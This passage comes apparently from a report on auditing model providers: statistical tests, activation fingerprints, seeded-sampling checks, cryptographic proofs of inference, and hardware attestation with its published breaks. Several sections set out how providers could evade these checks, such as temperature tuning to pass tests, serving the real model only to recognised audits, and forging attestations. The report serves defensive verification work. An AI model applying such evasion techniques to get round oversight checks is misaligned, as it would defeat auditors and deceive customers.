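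In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar each. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's released weights. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, chance would explain only one or two of these. Some services' outputs were further from those of Meta's weights than a different model's would have been. As with Kimi K2, the test can't show whether the cause was quantization, a formatting error or a deliberate swap.

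*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the provider, but typically a hundred from a trusted copy of the model. The test scores each answer by how highly the trusted copy ranks its tokens, then finds where the provider's answer falls among the hundred. If the provider runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any position, so the positions should spread evenly over many prompts. A cluster at one end suggests a different model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues say they haven't tried the test against a provider that knows about it, and Karvonen and colleagues add that it can't reliably distinguish 8-bit models from unquantized ones.

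A provider might also adjust a cheaper model until it passes a statistical test. Karvonen and colleagues demonstrated this against a simpler test, which measures how unlikely the provider's tokens are, on average, under the trusted copy. Quantization makes the tokens slightly less likely, but lowering the temperature offsets this. With a carefully chosen temperature, the test did little better than guessing. They argue that all distribution tests have this weakness, but they didn't try the attack on either of the tests above.

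### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

A model's internal computation contains far more information than its text. While processing each token, the model computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations, and a provider can send a compressed record of them with each answer. The verifier then runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and compares its activations with the record. This is faster than generating the answer again because the copy can process all the tokens at once.

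*TOPLOC* (Ong, Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compresses the record to 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token, by keeping only the largest activations in the model's last layer and their positions. The paper reports that the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in its tests, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues dispute this for quantization, because TOPLOC uses one threshold for all models and small deviations fall below it. When they fitted a threshold to each model instead, they could identify 4-bit models from TOPLOC's records of a few tokens.

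Their own version, Activation-DiFR, combines all the activations instead of selecting the largest. The provider and the verifier use a shared random seed (a starting number for a random-number generator) to produce the same table of random weights. Each uses the table to reduce a token's activations to a few numbers, perhaps eight, and the verifier measures the distance between the two results. This random mixing roughly preserves distances, so activations that were far apart usually stay far apart. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models they tried, four tokens were enough to separate 4-bit runs from honest ones perfectly. Activation-DiFR needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

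In both methods, the fingerprint shows that the advertised model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could have a cheaper model or a person write the answer, then run the text through the advertised model once and send a correct fingerprint.

Karvonen and colleagues reply that this saves the provider nothing, since it has to run the expensive model anyway. That seems too strong. They estimate that a model can process finished text three to five times as fast as it writes new text, so a provider could still save money by writing the answer with a cheap enough model. The cost also wouldn't deter someone who wanted to slip an advertisement or a malicious line of code into the answer.

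*INTELLECT-2* (2025), which trained a model partly on strangers' computers, therefore used TOPLOC together with separate checks on the sampling. Its verifiers could check a random selection of batches, paying for valid ones and penalizing invalid ones. The computers' owners didn't know which batches the verifiers would choose, so they risked a penalty if they cheated on any of them.

### Sharing the random seed

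Another method, Token-DiFR, checks the sampling and requires no extra data from the provider. Many samplers add a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit and choose the token with the highest total. The random numbers are generated from a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce them exactly.

Say that at temperature 1 the model is choosing between two tokens:

| | Logit | Random number | Total |
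|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Second token | 1.9 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

The verifier picks the second token. The score for this position is 0 if the provider's answer contains the second token, and 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3 if it contains the first. A rounding error in the third decimal place can't explain a gap of 0.3, so that score counts against the provider. But if the second random number had been 0.2, both totals would have been 2.1, and a tiny rounding error could have led an honest provider to choose the other token. Its score would then have been almost zero. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and caps each score so that one odd token doesn't dominate the average.

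The seed leaves a dishonest provider very little freedom to choose among the many answers that would otherwise be plausible. Karvonen and colleagues report that with the seed, the provider and the verifier choose the same token over 98% of the time, and that usually only two or three tokens are possible where they differ. Lowering a quantized model's temperature to hide the quantization defeated the simpler test, but not the one that uses the seed.

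In the paper's main result, Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. The AUC is the chance that the test scores a random quantized batch higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor who might accuse a company of fraud also needs very few false alarms, so the following table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B when the test may flag at most 1% of honest batches, on a scale where 0.5 is again guessing.

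| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit memory of the conversation | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Checking a thousand tokens still takes little compute, but many answers are shorter than that. If the client's lawyer wants to know which model wrote one 200-token summary, Token-DiFR may not be able to identify the model. It works best on a month of answers, but the result then applies to the month as a whole.

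### Different chips, different answers

Token-DiFR worked well on the two smaller models whatever hardware the provider used, but Qwen3-30B-A3B was less consistent. When provider and verifier both used the same software and Nvidia H200 chips, their tokens matched about 99.9% of the time, and the test could detect even the small change in temperature. Agreement fell to 97% when the provider used an older chip, the A100, and to 95% when it ran the model with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM.

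The version with 8-bit memory agreed 96% of the time, and the one with 4-bit weights 93%. By this measure, an honest provider using different software looked worse than one that had quietly compressed the model's memory. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results for this reason, and suggest that users decide which differences they will tolerate. A contract could settle this in advance by naming the software, chips and precision. Otherwise, the provider can argue that any deviation is harmless.

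The researchers also tested five public services that ran Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. They set the temperature to zero, so the random numbers had no effect and nobody had to share a seed. Two services had scores consistent with their advertised precision. The other three differed more from the reference, but two of them used an older conversation format, which probably explains much of the gap.

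Speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up models, also complicates testing. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large one accepts or rejects them. Karvonen and colleagues sketch how a verifier could handle this, but their method would require the provider to record how it chose each token, and they haven't tested it.

### Passing only the tests

A provider that recognizes a test can run the advertised model for that request and a cheaper one for everyone else. Tests at temperature zero are easy to recognize because few ordinary users choose that setting for everyday writing, so the provider could run the advertised model whenever it sees that setting. Zhao's argument about missing log entries also applies here. The auditor receives the same answers from this provider as from an honest one, and so cannot tell the two apart by analyzing those answers.

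The solution is to check ordinary requests afterwards. The firm could choose a seed for each request, save the prompt, the settings and the answer, and decide a month later which answers to check. A provider that cheated would then have to do so without knowing which answers the firm will check. The firm should choose the seeds, because a provider that chose them could try one after another until the model produced the answer the provider wanted. The provider should also sign its answers, because otherwise the firm could alter an answer and blame the provider.

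Random checks can miss a rare fault, just as samples of log entries can. Anthropic's first bug initially affected 0.8% of requests, and at that rate a sample of 100 requests has a 45% chance of containing no faulty ones. The faults were also unevenly spread, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. One customer's tests could therefore have found nothing while another customer was getting many faulty responses.

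For open models, this depends mainly on adoption. vLLM already lets users set a seed for each request, and the code for Token-DiFR is public. Providers would still have to accept seeds from customers and disclose how their samplers work. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that all providers adopt the same sampler, so that verifiers don't need separate code for each provider.

### When nobody outside has the weights

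Outsiders can't use fingerprints or seeds if they can't run the model. The developer of a closed model can use them to check its own service, which might have helped Anthropic find its bugs sooner. But customers would have to trust the developer's results. A cryptographic proof or evidence from the provider's hardware could in principle convince customers without revealing the weights.

Customers can still run black-box tests, which need only prompts and answers. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing a service's current answers with its earlier ones to see whether the model has changed. They also compared thirteen models, including five closed ones from OpenAI, using only the text of their answers. Their test distinguished every pair except some within the Llama family, where it succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

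A customer can also compare two services that sell the same closed model. Anthropic reports that the bug with the Thai and Chinese characters didn't affect Claude on other companies' platforms, so a comparison with one of those might have exposed it. But if both services got the same faulty model from the developer, the comparison wouldn't reveal the fault.

None of these comparisons identifies the model. If the client's lawyer finds that the service answers differently in October than it did in March, the lawyer knows that something has changed, but not whether the March model was the one the auditor had tested. Even detecting the change requires someone to have saved a few hundred answers in March.

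## Can a cryptographic proof show which model produced an answer?

Customers who can't run a closed model could still check its answers if the provider attached a cryptographic proof to each one. Researchers have built working systems that do this, and by November 2026 one could handle a model with 400 billion parameters. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than a statistical test. But producing it takes dozens of times as much computing as producing the answer, and it usually applies to a slightly altered version of the model.

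Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim to be proved as

*y* = F(*W*, *x*, *r*)

where *y* is the answer, *x* is the prompt, *r* is a random seed that the provider didn't choose, and *W* stands for the weights, which the provider has fixed with a public commitment. F is the exact procedure for computing an answer, including the model's architecture, its rounding and its sampler. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) states when a checker accepts a proof: some set of weights must match the commitment and make the declared architecture produce *y* from *x*.

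Cryptographers call a proof succinct if it is much smaller than the computation and checking it is much quicker than rerunning the computation. A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing except that the claim is true, so the model's weights stay secret. A proof system can have one property without the other.

### Turning the model into whole numbers

These proofs use exact equations between whole numbers, but models normally use floating-point arithmetic, and the rounding can change with the batch size. Designers therefore replace the model with a function on whole numbers that fixes every rounding decision in advance. Solberg's version also fixes the sampling by deriving the seed from a random number the customer sends.

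The provider runs this function and commits to the intermediate values using Merkle trees, as it did for the weights, so it can't change them later. Sable commits to roughly 600 billion numbers when Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, processes 16,384 tokens. The numbers don't fit in memory, so Sable works through the model one layer at a time and recomputes values instead of storing them. The provider then has to show that each number was computed correctly from the ones before it.

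### Checking a matrix product

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A checker can test a claimed product without redoing the multiplication. Take this claim, in which the last number should be 50:

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    claimed AB = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |                 | 43  51 |
```

The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 3, and multiplies B by them:

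5×1 + 6×3 = 23 and 7×1 + 8×3 = 31

Multiplying A by these results gives

1×23 + 2×31 = 85 and 3×23 + 4×31 = 193

If the claimed product were right, multiplying it by 1 and 3 would also give 85 and 193. Instead it gives 85 and 196, so the claim is false.

For two matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, this check takes 75 million multiplications, compared with 125 billion for the standard method of computing the product. If the checker picks from about two billion possible numbers, a false claim has at most about a one in two billion chance of passing. But the provider must commit to the product before learning the checker's numbers. A provider that knew the numbers would be 1 and 3 could change the top row from 19 and 22 to 22 and 21 and still pass, because both rows give 85.

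A customer usually can't do even this much, because the matrices are huge and the weights may be secret. The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund and colleagues published in 1992, leaves most of the work to the provider. The checker first combines the two rows using two more random numbers, say 1 and 2. The correct result is 85 + 2×193 = 471. The same combination of A's rows gives 7 and 10, so the provider has to show that

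7×23 + 10×31 = 471

To do this, it draws a straight line through each pair of numbers. The expression 7 + 3*t* equals 7 when *t* is 0 and 10 when *t* is 1, and 23 + 8*t* does the same for 23 and 31. The provider multiplies the two expressions and sends the result:

24*t*² + 125*t* + 161

The checker confirms that the values at 0 and 1, which are 161 and 310, add up to 471. The checker then picks a random *t*, say 5, where the formula gives 1,386. The checker now has only one product left to confirm, 22 × 63 = 1,386.

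A provider defending the wrong matrix would need a total of 85 + 2×196 = 477, so it would have to use a different formula. Two different formulas of this type agree for at most two values of *t*, so a random choice will almost certainly expose the cheat. In a real model, the sum might have 4,096 products. Each round halves that number, so twelve rounds leave one product. The provider then proves that the last two numbers match the matrices it committed to.

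If a proof has to convince people who weren't present, nobody can send the provider random numbers while it computes the proof. The provider instead gets them by hashing everything it has committed to so far. It can't choose the numbers, but it can privately try many variants of its commitments until a false proof passes. A one in two billion chance of success per attempt is therefore too high, so Sable draws its numbers from a far larger set. Solberg puts the chance that a false proof passes at about one in 10³¹ per attempt, after counting extra computation that every attempt requires.

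### Lookup tables and remainders

Some steps, such as the exponentials that turn scores into probabilities, aren't simple sums or products. For these, Sable uses a table of about 67 million rows that lists the correct output for every allowed input. The provider proves that each input-output pair it used appears in the table.

To save time, the proof works only with remainders after division by a prime number, in this case 2,130,706,433. A cheater could therefore pass off a false equation if both sides have the same remainder. If the prime were 7, for example, 3 × 4 = 5 would pass, because 12 and 5 have the same remainder. To prevent this, Sable also proves that the numbers in each equation are too small for it to happen. In one of Solberg's tests, the verifier rejected a forgery that used this trick, but accepted it after he removed one of the size limits.

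The lookups have a similar problem. The proof for 16,384 tokens makes about 700 billion of them, and it also keeps only the remainder of each count after dividing by 2,130,706,433, so a false pair used exactly that many times would count as zero. Sable avoids this by dividing the lookups into groups of about a billion.

### From zkLLM to Sable

zkLLM, which Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published in 2024, could prove models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives its time for the largest of these as 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens on one graphics processor, or more than thirteen minutes.

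Sable proves the computation of 4,096 tokens through all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, also on one graphics processor. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself and costs about 6.4 cents at public prices. Solberg reports that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token. Some of that difference probably comes from Sable's newer hardware, since the zkLLM figure is for an A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

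The proof is about 135 MiB (a MiB is slightly more than a million bytes), and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. An auditor could manage both, but a provider couldn't reasonably send a file that large with every chat reply.

Sable is not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals some numbers computed from the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all the weights of a closed model. A popular service would reach that number quickly. He therefore recommends the current version for open models, whose weights are already public. Customers of an open model still benefit, because they can check a proof without a machine that can run the model.

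The whole-number version also doesn't exactly match the original model. On Wikipedia text, its top choice for the next token matched the ordinary 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher than the 16-bit model's, while that of a common 8-bit version was 0.7% higher. However, whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test.

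A provider that wants to prove which model produced its answers must also serve this version to customers. For a single user, Solberg's server runs it about as fast as an 8-bit model. When the server generates 32 answers at once, it runs at 79% of the 8-bit model's speed, and it takes 2.7 times as long to process the 32 prompts.

### What FlashProve proves

Anthropic published FlashProve on 2 November 2026. The company says in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) that such proofs could reveal that a model was secretly substituted or that an attacker altered the text on its way to the user. It tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Unlike Sable, FlashProve is zero-knowledge, hiding the model's weights but not its architecture.

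| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 13 billion | 32 billion | 17 billion |
| Graphics processor | A100 | RTX PRO 6000 | H100 |
| Tokens proved or processed per second | 2.6 | 44 | 110 |
| Size of proof | under 0.2 MiB | 135 MiB | 18 MiB |
| Hides the weights | yes | no | yes |

The speed of 110 tokens per second is easy to misread. According to Solberg, each proof covers a window of up to 1,024 tokens, but by default it checks only the model's choice of the next token. The rest of the window is input. The speed is also an average over batches of 24 requests. *Maverick* (2026), which is about a different method despite its name, reports that proving a single next token after a 1,024-token prompt takes 58.8 seconds.

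Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes FlashProve's result as a proof that a specific model generated a specific reply. With the default setting, this is true only if the reply is one token long. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. It accepts some tokens other than the model's top choice, so a similar model's reply might also pass.

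FlashProve also doesn't check sampling or whether a reply is complete. If the model writes "The contract is valid unless the client objects" and the provider cuts the sentence after "valid", the shorter reply still passes.

Replies from an ordinary server are unlikely to pass the strict check even when the provider is honest. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies written with floating-point arithmetic matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. The two versions differed at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. If disagreements occurred independently at the lower rate, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout.

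The press accounts agree that making a proof takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much graphics-processor time as vLLM needs to process the same text. The ratio would be lower if the comparison were with generating a reply, because models process existing text faster than they generate new text. Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes, but one commitment lasts for about 16 million requests. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

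This is still a big improvement over an earlier system, VerInf, which needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). A company called Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but hasn't published its code.

The researchers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that the protocol is sound and zero-knowledge. Lean can't check whether they chose the right theorems to prove, so a person still has to read them. The guarantee doesn't cover the fast programs that make and check the protocol's proofs in practice, and Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the code all match. Anthropic also warns that the time taken to make a proof might leak information about the model's weights.

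### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

A customer who only wants to catch a provider using a very different model may not need a full proof. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the provider commit to all the model's activations but reveal only a few. The customer picks an activation in the last layer at random and checks that it follows from the committed activations in the layer before and the correct weights. The customer then picks one of those earlier activations, checks it the same way, and continues back to the prompt.

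Anchuri and colleagues found that checking activations along a path back to the prompt worked better than checking activations picked at random from the whole model. A wrong answer usually caused inconsistencies only in the late layers, so random checks elsewhere tended to pass. With the path method, preparing the evidence took milliseconds instead of minutes.

Their guarantee applies only when the provider used a model that behaves substantially differently from the advertised one. A lightly quantized copy may be too similar for the guarantee to apply, and a few samples can miss a small change to one answer. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, several natural ways of forging the activations failed, but a cleverer attack might succeed. The opened values also reveal some information about the model.

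Other researchers make a separate proof for each layer, as in NanoZK. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the computation by proving only a sample of the layers, for models of up to 70 billion parameters. If the checker samples 8 of 80 layers, a provider that cheats in only one layer escapes detection 90% of the time.

Another option is to ask two servers for the same answer and investigate only if they disagree. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum proposed this method, called refereed delegation, in 2011. A referee asks both servers for the state of their computation at the halfway point. If the states match, the error is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The referee keeps halving the disputed part until one step is left, then recomputes that step. For a computation of a million steps, the search takes about 20 questions.

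The referee always finds the right answer if at least one server is honest. If both servers use the same wrong model, they agree and nobody investigates. Honest servers must also get identical results, so differences in floating-point rounding could cause false disputes. For a closed model, a second company, perhaps a cloud provider that also sells access to the model, would need the weights.

*Maverick* applies the matrix check from earlier in this section more directly. The customer prepares short summaries of the weight matrices using secret random numbers, then uses them to check the server's multiplications. The server does no extra work. For Llama 4, the customer stores 3.3 GB instead of about 400 GB of weights. However, preparing the summaries requires access to the weights. The result probably can't convince a court either, since a customer who knows the secret numbers could forge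 a server response that passes the check.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a flawless proof for the summary the agent wrote on 6 March in the email case wouldn't let the client's lawyer determine whether the weights are any good. The provider could have committed to a model with the advertised architecture in which most layers do nothing. For an open model, anyone can check Sable's commitment by recomputing it from the published weights, but for a closed model the lawyer needs other evidence that the commitment belongs to the model the auditor tested.

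The prompt may also be misleading. It includes the operator's system prompt and every document the agent read, so a summary of a forged contract would still have a valid proof. If part of the prompt is secret, the lawyer can't tell whether it contains an instruction to leave out a particular clause.

A proof also doesn't establish when the provider ran the model. The provider could have answered with a cheaper model in March, then run the right one in April and proved that answer instead. To prevent this, the firm needs the original answer, signed by the provider. A proof of the model's text would also still be valid if the harness changed the recipient of an email after the model wrote the request.

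### Whether the obstacle is cost or theory

For a whole-number model, the remaining difficulty is mostly the amount of computing that proofs require. A provider could reduce it by proving only a few answers, provided that it signs every answer before learning which ones the customer will pick for proof. If a proof takes 50 times as much computing as an answer, proving one answer in a thousand would add about 5% to the computing bill. The provider would still have to serve the whole-number model to everyone.

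No system described here does everything a customer would want. Sable proves whole replies and contexts of up to 16,384 tokens but doesn't hide the weights, while FlashProve hides them but handles only 1,024 tokens, fewer than many contracts contain. Solberg says the techniques for adding zero knowledge to Sable are standard, although the combination would need its own security analysis. Building a system that hides the weights and handles long contexts would probably take several years of engineering at most, given how quickly the overhead of proving has fallen since 2024.

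Proving what an ordinary floating-point server computed is less settled. A proof that tolerates small rounding errors must prevent a dishonest provider from combining many of them to change the answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to solve this for unmodified servers, using random sampling and hidden prompts. Song isn't affiliated with Anthropic, despite the paper's title. The abstract reports 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and describes part of the zero-knowledge argument as still open. If the method holds up, providers could prove their answers without having to serve a different model.

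## Can hardware attest to what was run?

If proving each answer mathematically would take too much computing, a provider can use remote attestation, which means running the model on a processor that reports which software it has loaded. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives speeds of up to 98% of normal with the chip's protection switched on, whereas a cryptographic proof takes dozens of times as much computing as the answer itself. But the customer has to trust the company that made the chip, and attacks published since October 2025 suggest that the customer also has to trust anyone who can open the server.

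The processor relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of the machine whose contents even the administrator shouldn't be able to read or change. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a TEE as separating three roles: a cloud company runs the chip, a manufacturer such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data. The main TEEs in today's servers are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Both protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares hardware with others. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, the customer has to trust the processor but not the memory chips, the attached devices or the cloud company's software.

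### How a chip vouches for its software

Suppose the firm in the email case wants to check its model provider's server before sending it the client's papers. IBM's *Beyond bits and bytes* describes the exchange for SGX, an older Intel design, and newer TEEs follow much the same steps:

1. The processor hashes each piece of software as it loads and combines the hashes into one value, called the measurement.
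2. The firm sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
3. The software in the TEE requests a report that contains the measurement and the random number.
4. The processor, or a special program from its manufacturer, signs the report with a secret key.
5. The firm checks the signature using the manufacturer's public certificates.
6. The firm compares the measurement with that of a build it has approved.
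7. If everything matches, the firm sends the papers.

A common way to combine the hashes is

*m*ₙ = H(*m*ₙ₋₁, H(*p*ₙ))

where *p*ₙ is the *n*th program to load and *m*ₙ is the measurement so far. As in a hash chain, a change to any program changes the final value. The random number prevents the provider from reusing a report from last month, when it may have been running different software.

The measurement is only a hash, so the firm also needs to know what software it stands for. If the provider publishes the source code and a build process that always produces the same file, anyone can compute the measurement. Otherwise the firm may learn that the server runs build 212 without knowing what build 212 does. An approved program can also have a security hole, and the chip will still attest to it.

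The weights need a separate check because they often load after the machine has started. The serving software can hash them and reject any that don't match the provider's commitment. The firm can rely on the result because it has already checked the software.

Most systems attest only when a machine starts, as Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a draft from the American research organisation MITRE. An intruder could therefore load unauthorised code an hour later without affecting the report. They propose repeating some checks while the machine runs, by default every 60 seconds, including checks on the core of the operating system and on which programs start. They admit that an attacker who stays within the machine's usual pattern of behaviour would pass.

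### Tying an answer to the machine

The provider could show the firm a perfect report from one server and send the firm's prompts to another. To prevent this, the software in the TEE creates a key pair and keeps the secret key inside the TEE. It puts a hash of the public key into the report before the processor signs the report. If the firm uses that public key to encrypt its connection, only the attested software can read the prompts and reply. Spina and colleagues want this for every connection that uses TLS, the encryption behind secure websites.

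A TLS connection can convince the firm but not a court, because both ends share the keys that protect the messages, so the firm could have made up the transcript. The software in the TEE should therefore also sign each answer, together with the time and hashes of the prompt and the weights. The client's lawyer could check the signature with the public key, then check that key against the attestation report. If the hardware is sound, this gives the lawyer much of what a cryptographic proof would, and it works with an ordinary floating-point model.

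Many firms reach models through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to several providers. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) puts the gateway's software in a TEE and issues a signed confirmation covering one request, the response the gateway delivered, and the charge. The gateway's administrators stay outside the part that handles the messages. The tests covered 41 scenarios, including route changes and attempts to use the wrong key, and a prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro hardware with a single route. The confirmation can show which provider the gateway contacted, but the provider might still have run a cheaper model.

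A provider can also sign its answers without special hardware. *AEX* (2026) proposes an extension to existing model services in which the provider signs commitments to the request and the complete output. This would give the firm the signed original answer it needs to demand a proof later, but the firm would still have only the provider's word about which model ran.

### Adding a graphics processor

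Large language models mostly run on graphics processors, which need their own attestation. Nvidia fuses a secret signing key into each of its newer graphics processors at the factory and never exposes it to software. When a server starts, Nvidia's verification service compares reports from the graphics processor and the main processor with known good values. If they match, the model's owner can release the key that decrypts the weights. Nvidia says this check typically happens only once, at startup.

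To tie the two reports together, Spina and colleagues require the number in the graphics processor's report to be computed from the same inputs as the one in the main processor's report, such as the firm's random number and the hash of the connection's public key. This prevents a provider from combining today's report from one chip with last week's from another. A server with eight graphics processors has to produce a report for each, and if any report fails, the whole server fails.

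How the firm checks these reports affects whom it has to trust. It can check an AMD processor's signature itself with AMD's public certificates. If it uses Nvidia's service, it has to trust Nvidia to run that service honestly as well as to make the chip properly. Some cloud companies do part of the checking and return a signed result, so the firm also has to trust them to be accurate and honest. Spina and colleagues don't rank these arrangements, but want every attestation to include which one was used.

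### TRACE and other records

TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is an open format for attested records of what an agent did. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced in August that it would take over the governance. The example record in *TRACE v0.1* is for a payments agent and includes the following fields:

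| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights |
| Runtime | Type of TEE and the measurement |
| Policy | Hash of the rules, their version and whether the software enforced them |
| Data class | "Confidential" |
| Tool calls | Hash of the transcript and the number of calls |
| Build | Hash of the software and the service that built it |
| Appraisal | A named verifier's verdict on the attestation |
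| Registry | Link to an entry in a public Merkle-tree log |

Such a record for 6 March would help the client's lawyer establish which approval policy the agent's software had loaded and whether enforcement was on. The record wouldn't contain the email, so the firm would also have to keep the transcript and hand it over.

Some of these fields are better supported than others. TRACE's reference software runs in a TEE at the point where the agent calls its tools, so the chip can attest to that software and the policy it applies. But the example gives a hash of the weights of one of Anthropic's Claude models, which customers normally rent and which runs on other machines. Unless the model also runs in the attested environment, the software presumably has to copy that hash from someone else's claim. The example also has an issue time in June 2025 but a registry entry dated June 2026. This is surely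 a mistake in made-up data, but checking the signature wouldn't have caught it.

OPAQUE's chief executive told reporters that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did", according to Infosecurity Magazine. That is too strong. An action that bypasses the attested software never enters the record, just as an email that bypasses the gateway never enters the gateway's log. TRACE is also still a developer preview. People downloaded it nearly 135,000 times in ten weeks, but such counts usually include automated installations, so they don't show how many firms use it. (The Linux Foundation's announcement also named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine has since learned that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE removed this from their statements.)

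Apple applies attestation to a whole service in Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple records the measurement of each software release in a public append-only log and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. A user's phone encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurement is in the log. The log covers only software releases, so it doesn't show which model wrote a particular summary. Apple makes the chips, writes the software and runs the service, so its users depend on one company for all three.

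At the other extreme, *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes running most models on personal computers and office workstations. The design includes cryptographic provenance, so that a computer could issue a certificate with each answer. The proposal comes from two independent researchers, and parts of it are the subject of patent applications. Attestation is hard in this case because the certificates would come from machines that belong to the people using them.

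### What TEE.fail broke

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company announced *TEE.fail*, an attack on the TEEs in current servers. They observed the traffic between the processor and its memory with a device that cost less than \$1,000 to build. Earlier work had estimated the cost of such equipment at around \$170,000.

On an Intel server that had all its security updates, Chuang and colleagues extracted a secret key on which its attestations depend. They could then sign a report for any software, on any computer, without using a trusted execution environment (TEE). On AMD's newest server chips, they extracted a signing key from ordinary software inside a protected virtual machine, which also breaks a central guarantee of the TEE. That key isn't the one that signs AMD's attestations, although some accounts give the impression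 that they extracted that one too.

They defeated Nvidia's attestation without breaking into a graphics processor. With a forged report from the main processor, they could pass off a genuine attestation from a graphics processor in another computer as their own. One program they ran this way, a chat interface for language models, passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no TEE protection. The shared random number that Spina and colleagues require would block an old report, but probably not a new one that the attacker requests from the other computer.

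The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. A hacker on the internet or another customer of the same cloud company can't do it, but the server's owner can meet both conditions with little difficulty. According to Schneier, the attack takes three minutes to complete.

The underlying weakness is in how these processors encrypt memory. They always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer can recognise repetitions. They also don't check whether the data they read back are the latest version. Intel and AMD left out these freshness checks so that they could protect larger memories, according to researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2025) who developed a related attack, Battering RAM. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers had stronger protection but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, while the server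 version supports 1 TB.

### Whether physical attacks count

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the threat model for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise says the research doesn't change the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. Both companies had said so before the attack, but a customer could easily miss this because the SEV-SNP primer lists the memory and the wires to it as untrusted, then excludes attacks that insert a device between them.

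Schneier objects that physical access is the threat TEEs are supposed to protect against, and many people do buy them for that reason. Chuang and colleagues found several blockchain projects that use TEEs to avoid trusting whoever operates the machines. In BuilderNet, one of these projects, a dishonest operator could have used the attack to trade ahead of other users without being detected. But the manufacturers never promised protection against someone with physical access, and that would probably matter in court.

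Newer attacks are cheaper, and at least one doesn't require physical access. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes a device costing under \$200, disclosed in September 2026, that makes a processor read outdated data as current. The researchers used it to take full control of virtual machines protected by Intel's TDX and to forge attestations, though the effect on AMD was more limited. Intel and AMD again replied that physical attacks are out of scope. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a purely software attack on an older AMD generation, EPYC Milan. It extracts the secret seed behind the key that signs the chip's attestations, so physically securing the server is not enough to protect them.

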